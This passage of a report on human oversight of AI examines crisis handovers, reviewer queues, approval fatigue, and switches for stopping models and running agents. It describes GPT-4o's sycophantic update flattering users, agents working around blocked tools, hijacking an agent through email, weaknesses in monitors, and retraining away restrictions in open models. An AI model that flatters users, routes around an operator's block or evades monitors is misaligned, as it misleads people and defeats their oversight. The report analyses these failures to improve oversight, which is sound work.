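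The Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued the final rules in April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and the rules took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

It is less clear whether the final rules still require a human takeover. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises Article 13 as a duty to identify risks to users promptly and take emergency measures. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, says platforms must detect emotional distress and intervene in crises. Neither summary mentions human operators, but both are too brief to show that the final rules dropped the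 takeover requirement.

Staffing needs depend heavily on whether a person takes over the conversation or the user sees a helpline notice, which costs almost nothing. Suppose a companion service has 10 million conversations a day, 0.1 per cent of them trigger the crisis rule, and each takeover lasts half an hour. If a person took over every triggered conversation, the service would need 5,000 hours of staff time, or 625 eight-hour shifts, every day.

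### A suspected threat

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account for possible misuse. Staff reviewed whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account but did not report it to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about eight months later, according to Canadian police, the 18-year-old suspect killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before killing herself.

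O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to contact the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm publicly pressing OpenAI for more information, so it is not a neutral source. In both accounts, the classifier flagged the right person and people reviewed the case, but the handover failed at the threshold for calling the police.

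OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a means and a time, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, regular reviews of its automated detection thresholds, and referrals to local helplines for users in distress.

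According to the letter, OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", apparently before the attack. New criteria help with an old case only if someone reviews it again, and the letter doesn't mention such a review.

OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return. After the attacker's name became public, the company found that she had used a second account, which its detection system had missed. A ban stops one account, but the person may go on planning, and if they open another account, reviewers may not connect the new conversations with the old ones.

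Lowering the threshold for referrals has drawbacks. In a statement that Edelson quotes, OpenAI said that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. If a company refers 1,000 users a year and ten of them would otherwise have attacked someone, the police also contact 990 people who posed no such danger. That may be acceptable if the contact is a conversation with a trained officer, but much less so if armed police come to the door.

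### How many reviewers a service needs

Crisis and threat handovers both depend on someone being free to read the case. The classifier in the earlier base-rate example flagged about 11,400 of a million conversations. Reading them at ten minutes each takes about 1,900 hours, or nearly 240 eight-hour shifts. A service handling a million conversations a day would need that many reviewers every day, and over 200 of the shifts would be spent on harmless conversations. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent would reduce the total to about 40 shifts.

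Even 240 reviewers could not keep up if the flags filled all their time, because cases arrive unevenly. A reviewer with nothing to read at ten o'clock can't use that time for a case that arrives at eleven. After a busy spell, the team can clear the backlog only with its spare capacity. A team that is busy 95 per cent of the time has half the spare capacity of one that is busy 90 per cent of the time, so it takes twice as long to clear the same backlog.

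Suppose cases arrive at random and review times vary randomly around an average of s. For a single reviewer, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of

s × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. The table shows the result for ten-minute reviews, along with the wait when ten reviewers share one queue.

| Load | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers |
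|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 16.5 hours | 96 minutes |

The larger team has shorter waits because a case waits only when all ten reviewers are busy. But its average wait still grows more than tenfold between 90 and 99 per cent load. The team would usually meet a one-hour target at 95 per cent load but often miss it at 99. At 100 per cent, the wait has no stable average because the queue keeps growing.

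An operator can put the most urgent cases first, but the rest then wait longer, and a case that the classifier underrates may wait the longest. Faster reviews would also shorten the queue. At two minutes per case, 11,400 flags take fewer than 50 shifts, but two minutes may not be enough to tell a violent short story from a plan for violence.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

The waiting times in the table assume that cases arrive independently, but in an emergency many systems may need help at once for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they should proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark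 signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

The cars idled while they waited, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The city's transportation authority describes more than 1,500 stalled cars (SFCTA, 2026), but there may have been fewer cars because one car can stop several times. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

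City dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo by phone. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, they called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests from its cars. From 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, requires operators of driverless cars to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

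In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Outsiders can't calculate how busy these workers normally are. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies told Senator Ed Markey how often their remote staff intervene.

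A surge in requests can quickly exceed what the workers can handle, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose each of the fleet's 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The cars then make 50 requests a minute, and 70 workers can answer 140. During a power cut, 1,500 cars might each reach a dark traffic light every two minutes and ask for help every time. They would make 750 requests a minute, more than five times what the workers could answer.

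The order of the answers matters too. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street may require freeing particular cars first. A queue that treats each car separately could send help to a car that is still blocked by another.

As the power cut continued, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. It has since given the cars more information about outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. It also told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no number. Reducing the number of requests is the most direct way to relieve the queue, but it also removes a human check in unusual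 conditions. That is safe only if the remote workers nearly always confirmed what the car would have done anyway.

### When nobody answers in time

A system that waits for a person needs a default for when nobody replies. The operator should choose the state in which further delay does the least harm. For a robotaxi, that means parking at the kerb, since a car waiting in a junction blocks traffic. For an agent that pays invoices, it means leaving the invoice unpaid.

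If a reviewer doesn't respond, the system should treat the action as refused. Otherwise an attacker could get a dangerous action through by flooding the reviewers with requests, just as they could by overloading a filter that fails open. Claude Code uses this cautious default in one case. When a separate classifier has blocked too many of the agent's actions, Claude Code asks the user what to do, or shuts the agent down if it is running without a screen on which to ask, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

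In a crisis, the default should depend on the kind of message. The app can show a helpline number immediately, without a reviewer. OpenAI doesn't alert a user's nominated contact without human review, so the contact hears nothing while reviewers are overwhelmed. Sending the alert automatically after an hour would bring help sooner in real emergencies, but if only one flag in eight is correct, as in the base-rate example, seven out of eight alerts would alarm a friend for no reason. An operator could let users choose, when they nominate a contact, whether alerts wait for review or go out automatically after an hour.

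When reviewers run out of time on a suspected threat, the system can pass the case to a second team and restrict the account until someone has read the case. It should not automatically close the case or call the police.

### How closely people read approval requests

When an agent asks for approval, the user normally sees the proposed action and answers yes or no. For a long time, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's earlier figures, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent of the proposed actions were harmless.

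Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

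"Auto mode", in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that it had allowed. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have added very little protection, raising the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the results to justify changing the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes couldn't damage their own projects, so developers working on their own code may be more careful. The 89 per cent figure doesn't hold everywhere, either. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic said then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

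Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their mode and may choose differently for different kinds of work.

Some of the 97 per cent may reflect habit, since many users switch the requests off. As of June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either bypassed all approvals at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals bypassed.

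Experienced users rely more on interrupting the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study from February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 to about 9 per cent of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

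Interruption works only if the user is watching and the damage is slow enough to stop. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), then because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). These figures show that people steer the agent, but they are weak evidence that people catch dangerous actions. Human involvement also fell as the work got harder, from 87 per cent of tool calls on simple tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones.

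Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, also affects trained professionals. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms along with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82 per cent to under 50 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

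Laws and official policies often assume more of the reviewer than this evidence supports. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies can therefore make faulty systems look acceptable without making them safer. He proposed requiring evidence that a form of oversight works before an agency relies on it.

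### When approval works

Defenders of human approval can reply that these results come from asking people to approve too many small actions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes what the user will get, whereas a single command may make sense only as part of a longer sequence. The comparison shows that users read plans and are willing to reject them, but it doesn't prove that they catch more danger in plans, since they may reject a plan because they want something else.

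On this view, approval works when requests are few and specific, and the actions can be reversed. Making requests rare isn't enough on its own, because the testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Each request also has to include enough information for the approver to judge it. For example, the pharmacist has a reason to stop if the request reads "Cancel this patient's warfarin and issue no replacement", but not if it reads "Run database update?"

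Being able to undo an action protects the patient when the pharmacist approves it by mistake. But irreversible actions most need a second opinion, so an operator can't seek approval only for actions that are easy to undo. The operator can make more actions reversible by delaying their effect, for example by holding each cancellation for an hour after approval and keeping the old prescription valid until then.

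Auto mode reduces the number of requests by asking a person only after repeated blocks. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In Anthropic's earlier test on ordinary work, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of actions. At that rate, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average, so most shorter sessions that reach 20 blocks probably involve either real risk or a task that the classifier repeatedly misclassifies.

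The pharmacy could use a similar arrangement. Suppose its agent makes 400 changes a day, of which 392 are routine and easy to undo. The agent can make those without asking, and a pharmacist decides whether to allow the other eight. The operator can occasionally insert a dangerous request that never runs, as Anthropic did in its study, and record how often the pharmacist refuses it.

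## Switching off a model or a service

A pharmacist who refuses a proposed cancellation prevents one mistake. If a new model version is making mistakes across the service, the operator has to stop that version everywhere, and has controls for this at several points between the customer's screen and the servers.

### Six controls

| Control | What stops at once | What continues | How the operator reverses it |
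|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | One function, such as dose advice, in the operator's own app | The rest of the app, and any other program that calls the model | Sets the flag back |
| Refusing new requests at the gateway | Every new request | Answers already in progress | Reopens the gateway, preferably a little at a time |
| Revoking API keys, the codes that identify a program to the model's supplier | New calls from every program that uses the key | Programs with other keys and, in some systems, temporary passes that the key obtained earlier | Issues new keys and installs them in every program |
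| Blocking an account or region | Requests from that account, or from network addresses in that region | Everyone else, including a blocked person with a second account or a disguised location | Removes the entry from the block list |
| Rolling back to an earlier version | New answers from the faulty version | The service itself, and any faulty data the version has saved | Releases a repaired version |
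| Unloading the model from its servers | All use of the model on those servers, including answers in progress | The model's file in storage, and copies on other servers | Loads the file again and tests it |

A feature flag takes effect only when a program reads it. Many programs store a copy of the setting and refresh it at intervals. If the interval is a minute, some copies of the pharmacy's app will keep giving dose advice for up to a minute after the change.

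Refusing requests can increase traffic, because customers' programs often retry automatically after an error. If every program sends each request four times, a gateway that normally receives 50,000 requests a minute will receive 200,000. An operator that restores access all at once may overload the model it has just repaired.

A rollback replaces the faulty model with an earlier version but leaves stored data, including conversations, unchanged. If the faulty version wrongly told a customer to take ten tablets, the earlier version will receive that advice as input along with the customer's next question. The operator may therefore have to clear the affected conversations as well. A rollback can also make things worse if the surrounding software no longer works with the earlier version.

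Unloading the model also cuts off programs that bypass the gateway, such as a forgotten internal test. Undoing it is slow, because a server that reads 5 gigabytes a second needs more than three minutes to load a one-terabyte model, and by then the operator may have assigned the server's chips to other work. A sensible order is to close the gateway, let the current answers finish and then unload the model.

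### Where the time goes

Engineers call the last stage of the time to stop, when answers already in progress finish, "draining". As a formula:

time to stop = detection + decision + propagation + draining.

Suppose a service handles 50,000 requests a minute and an update makes 2 per cent of the answers faulty, or 1,000 a minute.

| Stage | Minutes | Faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 5,000 |
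| Decision | 20 | 20,000 |
| Propagation | 3 | 3,000 |
| Draining | 2 | 2,000 |
| Total | 30 | 30,000 |

The service produces two-thirds of the faulty outputs while people decide what to do. The figures for propagation and draining are upper limits, because the faulty copies stop one after another. If they stop at an even rate, those two stages produce about 2,500 faulty outputs instead of 5,000.

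Instant propagation would therefore prevent at most 3,000 faulty outputs, whereas an on-duty engineer who had the authority to stop the service and did so within two minutes would prevent 18,000. The operator can also send 90 per cent of requests to the previous version as soon as the alarm sounds, before deciding whether to stop the service. The service would then produce about 2,000 faulty outputs during a 20-minute discussion.

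Many engineers also limit the damage by first releasing an update to a small share of traffic. At 1 per cent of traffic, the same 30 minutes would produce 300 faulty outputs. But detection takes longer, because the monitors receive ten faulty answers a minute instead of 1,000.

A 20-minute delay in closing the service isn't necessarily a sign of incompetence. Closing it prevents 1,000 faulty answers a minute but also 49,000 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a faulty answer does more than 49 times as much harm as a good answer does good. That is easily true if the fault is a wrong dose, but not if it is a clumsy sentence. If a fallback can give answers worth 90 per cent as much, the threshold falls from 49 times to 4.9, so an operator with a good fallback can justify stopping the main model on weaker evidence.

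Operators can do some of this weighing in advance. After the events of June 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring each new jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, the company promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Staff wouldn't then have to argue about what a high score requires.

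Even a fast switch works only if someone presses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee did. He died ten days later. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents. The 80 per cent figure is rough, because two language models classified the incidents and public reports may leave out a quiet shutdown.

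### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The decision to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 came from outside Anthropic. On the night of Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, called administration officials about its own researchers' method of getting past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

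Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early in the day and failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order took the form of an export licence requirement, according to a Harvard Law Review essay.

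Many reports repeat the 90-minute deadline, but they rest on little independent evidence. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) relays the Axios story. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* cites a company spokesperson who told Politico that the demand came with a deadline. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. Anthropic was probably given the deadline by phone, before any written order existed. It would have expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived, and both models were still running then. The written order took effect immediately.

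Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at about 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At about 9:26 p.m., Amazon's cloud service AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). Axios reports that users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. The shutdown took between three and a half and five hours from the letter, but this is a poor measure of how fast the switch works, because Anthropic's leaders were still talking to the government for part of the evening.

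Anthropic's other models stayed available. The State of AI, a little-known site, reports that sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors and that new requests went to a weaker model. In other companies' products, requests could simply fail. At 4:25 the next morning, Netlify, a web-hosting company whose gateway passes customers' requests to AI models, posted a notice about failing Fable requests, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, although the model didn't return until July.

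Restoring the models took far longer than switching them off. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency considered its first changes inadequate, a US official says in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. The company promised to restore it on other companies' clouds as quickly as possible, and it was working on Amazon's Bedrock the same day, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Wider access to Mythos 5 still needed government agreement.

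### How finely a switch can cut

An operator can shut off part of a service only on the basis of information it already records. Anthropic knew which model each request named, so it could withdraw two models and leave the rest running. It couldn't block users by nationality because it didn't have that information.

Location is a poor substitute for nationality, because a French engineer working in Boston connects from an American IP address, and an American on holiday in Paris from a French one. Cutting off access by organisation doesn't work either, because an American company may employ people from dozens of countries, as Anthropic does.

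Even a good nationality check would have struggled to satisfy this order, which allowed no exceptions. If a service had 100 million foreign users and the check caught 99.9 per cent of them, 100,000 would keep their access in breach of the order. The operator could instead admit only people who have proved their citizenship, but it would have to collect and protect identity documents from every citizen who wanted to keep using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality.

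A finer switch might not have kept Fable 5 available to Americans. In Axios' later account, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night and said the order would in effect take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the US official. If that was the goal, the government might have written a broader order had Anthropic been able to sort its users.

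Preparation would still have helped with restoring access. The government first let named organisations back onto Mythos 5, and an operator can identify such a group from its customer list. An operator that has already grouped its accounts by how thoroughly it has vetted them can propose this kind of partial service on the first day instead of the fourteenth. *The Once and Future Fable 2* argues more broadly that people who haven't worked out how to take down a model will do it haphazardly when they have to.

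### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI, by contrast, had a working earlier version to go back to when an update went wrong in April 2025. The update, which it finished releasing on Friday 25 April, made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes the incident.

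By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

Detection was the weak stage, because OpenAI's tests before release didn't measure sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the other measurements looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. A circuit breaker that counted users' negative ratings would therefore probably not have opened.

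At ChatGPT's scale, the rollback took longer to reach users than Anthropic's shutdown did, as would be expected. An operator only has to refuse requests to shut a model down, but to roll one back it has to load the old version on enough servers to carry the traffic before removing the new one. Users lose very little in a rollback.

Anthropic had no comparable rollback option. Fable 5 was three days old, and the government objected to what people could do with the model, not to a recent change in its behaviour. The closest equivalent was to move users to Opus 4.8, which remained available.

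### Copies the developer cannot reach

Anthropic needed Amazon's cooperation to remove its models from Amazon's cloud. Amazon acted the same evening, but a developer that depends on another company's servers has to ask that company to remove a model, so the shutdown time includes however long the company takes to respond.

On isolated government networks, the developer may have no switch. This became a central issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk, partly because it argued that Anthropic might interfere with its models during military operations. In April 2026, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no kill switch for them once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026).

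*Anthropic vs DoW 6* summarises a sworn statement in which Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy says that the company can't access or change a model after handing it to a third-party cloud provider. According to the statement, the cloud provider and the department's security reviewers must approve any new version before it replaces the old one. Anthropic therefore can't disable the model by sending an update on its own.

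Anthropic had an interest in giving this account, because a hidden switch would have supported the government's case. The government had good reason to contest it. But S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government's lawyer did not dispute at a hearing that Anthropic can't alter or cut off a deployed model, though he mentioned a continuing audit.

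In August a judge ruled largely for Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats the lack of backdoor access as undisputed. It also describes a monitor in Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, that records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene. Anthropic can't see the scores. Its ban on using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare is purely contractual, and Anthropic would have no direct way to notice if the department broke it.

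The court's finding that neither side disputes this is good evidence about Claude on the department's systems, though weaker than an engineer's inspection would be. It doesn't rule out a developer building a remote switch into a model for a government. A government would have good reason to refuse such a switch, since anyone who stole control of it could disable the model during an operation.

Open-weight models are harder to switch off. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it. The developer can take down its own copy, ask websites to do the same and refuse to license later versions to anyone who misuses the model, but it can't delete files from other people's computers. If 100,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 99 per cent of them delete it, 1,000 copies remain, and these can be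 copied again to replace the ones that were deleted.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, check or restrict a model while it runs. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but Ansari finds it ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium ability. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Anyone who retrains an open model can remove the restrictions inside it. Controls outside the model, such as a hosting company's power to close an account, can still work after retraining, but they apply only to people who use that company.

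Downloadable models also limit what withdrawing a closed one can achieve. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has released earlier Kimi models for download. Stopping Fable 5 worldwide could not remove an ability that people can get from a model on their own machines. The withdrawal could still matter for anything that only Fable 5 can do, which is why the government and Anthropic disagreed about what the report showed.

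### Firms that depend on a stopped model

A shutdown also harms people who did nothing wrong. Axios reported that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered when Mythos 5 became unavailable. A company that uses such a model to find vulnerabilities in its own software immediately loses that help, but the shutdown doesn't affect attackers who rely on other models.

When a model is switched off, the damage to an ordinary business depends partly on whether its software specifies alternatives. If the pharmacy's software requests only Fable 5, every request fails. If it lists other models, requests go to the next one, though prompts tuned for Fable may produce worse answers there. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security, who advises firms to list where they use AI, which providers each process relies on, and what data those models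 can reach. Guccione expects smaller companies to suffer most because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

A second supplier helps only if it has spare capacity. Suppose one provider carries 40 per cent of all traffic and two others carry 30 per cent each. If the largest stops and its traffic splits evenly between the other two, each receives two-thirds more traffic. They may have to limit requests from everybody, including customers who never used the stopped model. A firm that needs guaranteed service has to reserve capacity beforehand and pay for it even while the main model is working.

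Firms that worry about a supplier's kill switch often lack one of their own. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but the figure was well above its own forecast of 60 per cent.

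Customers who depend on a model have a reason to oppose remote switches. After the June withdrawal, people across Europe renewed calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and data under a country's own control, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. A government that runs its own copy of a model can't be cut off by a foreign order, but the developer also can't stop that copy if it later proves dangerous.

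### Commercial pressure against stopping

The operator of a commercial model loses revenue as soon as the model is stopped, and may permanently lose customers to competitors. If stopping the model prevents a disaster, that benefit is invisible. Employees therefore have a reason to delay, because they would have to explain the obvious loss from a needless stop but might never have to explain waiting an extra 20 minutes.

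People disagreed about whether Anthropic waited too long in June. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access itself. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and the flaws minor. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the government's response was out of proportion. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but it had a commercial reason to resist either way.

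An operator can reduce this conflict by giving the switch to staff whose pay and promotion don't depend on sales, and by agreeing in advance not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith. It can also write refunds for safety stops into its contracts, so customers know what they will receive and managers don't have to negotiate during an emergency.

Commercial pressure can also speed up a stop. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, without a government order, after many users mocked its flattery and complained. But the users in the earlier trial had liked the update. If most customers enjoy a faulty model's outputs, or if the harm falls on people who aren't customers, an operator that relies on complaints may be slow to stop the model.

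## Stopping an agent that is already acting

When an operator withdraws a model, the model stops producing text. If it was driving an agent, tool calls it made earlier may still be moving money or changing records. The program that carries out these calls usually runs on another company's servers, so it can keep working after the model has stopped.

Suppose the model in the pharmacy chain's payment agent has written ten payment instructions, and the program has sent four to the bank and queued the other six. If the supplier cuts off the model, the program can still send the queued six. If the pharmacy shuts down the program, those six are never sent, but the bank still processes the first four.

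### Six places to intervene

Perez lists six sites at which someone can halt a running agent.

| Site | What a stop there achieves | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model writes nothing more | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses one tool | The program may retry, substitute another tool or find another route | Operator |
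| The server that runs the agent's program | The program stops | Someone can start the program again elsewhere | Operator or its cloud provider |
| The servers that run the model | The model answers no requests | The program, with its tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The chips | The system loses its processors | Chips already in use, because export controls cover buying chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
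| The power supply | The equipment goes dark | Effects in other systems | Utility or data center |

Cutting off one tool often fails to stop an agent because developers build agents to work around errors such as timeouts. If its database tool stops responding, an agent may try again or reach the same database through a command line. The program that runs the model should therefore handle a deliberate block itself. The tool can return a code meaning that the operator has stopped the task, and the program can then end the run without calling the model again.

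Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that staff need to work out what the agent did. No stop at any of the six sites reverses changes the agent has already made outside its own program, such as sending a message, placing an order or editing a record, even if the operator owns the system that was changed. Perez mentions one more site, the channel that agents use to communicate with each other, which matters to an operator that runs many agents at once.

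Perez's study of AI incidents includes 35 cases in which an autonomous system caused harm and no stop was in place, though one was possible. In 30 of them, the missing element was technical. Of those 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study offers little evidence about agents like the pharmacy's.

### How abruptly to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately and coasts or drops to rest. In category 1, it brakes under control and then loses power. In category 2, it stops under control and stays powered, for example so that a motor can keep holding up a heavy load. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power could start moving again.

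An agent's equivalent of power is a running program with credentials that let it act. The table applies the categories to two of the pharmacy's jobs.

| Category | Equivalent for an agent | Halfway through a payment | Halfway through a data migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kill the program and revoke its credentials immediately | The bank may have paid an invoice that the pharmacy's books show as unpaid | Some records are in the new table and others only in the old one |
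| 1 | Finish or undo the current step, then kill the program and revoke its credentials | The agent records the bank's reply and shuts down | The agent finishes its current batch, notes where it stopped and shuts down |
| 2 | Make no more changes, but keep the program running and its access in place | The agent waits and can still look up whether the payment went through | The agent waits, but if it has locked the table, pharmacists can't update it |

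The choice depends mainly on whether the operator still trusts the agent. If a supplier rings to say its bank details have changed, the agent is still working properly, so the pharmacy can let it finish the current step or pause it. If an attacker's email has taken control of the agent, any further step may serve the attacker, even one that looks like cleanup. The pharmacy should stop the agent immediately and have a person or a separate program deal with any unfinished work.

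A controlled stop also needs a time limit, in case it never finishes. If the agent makes 20 changes a minute and the operator allows 30 seconds before killing the program, the agent can make at most about ten more changes.

An agent restarted after an immediate stop may find a paid invoice marked as unpaid and pay it again. To prevent this, the program can give each payment an identifier based on the invoice number. If the bank's system supports such identifiers, it will recognise the second request as a duplicate and pay only once.

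### A safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

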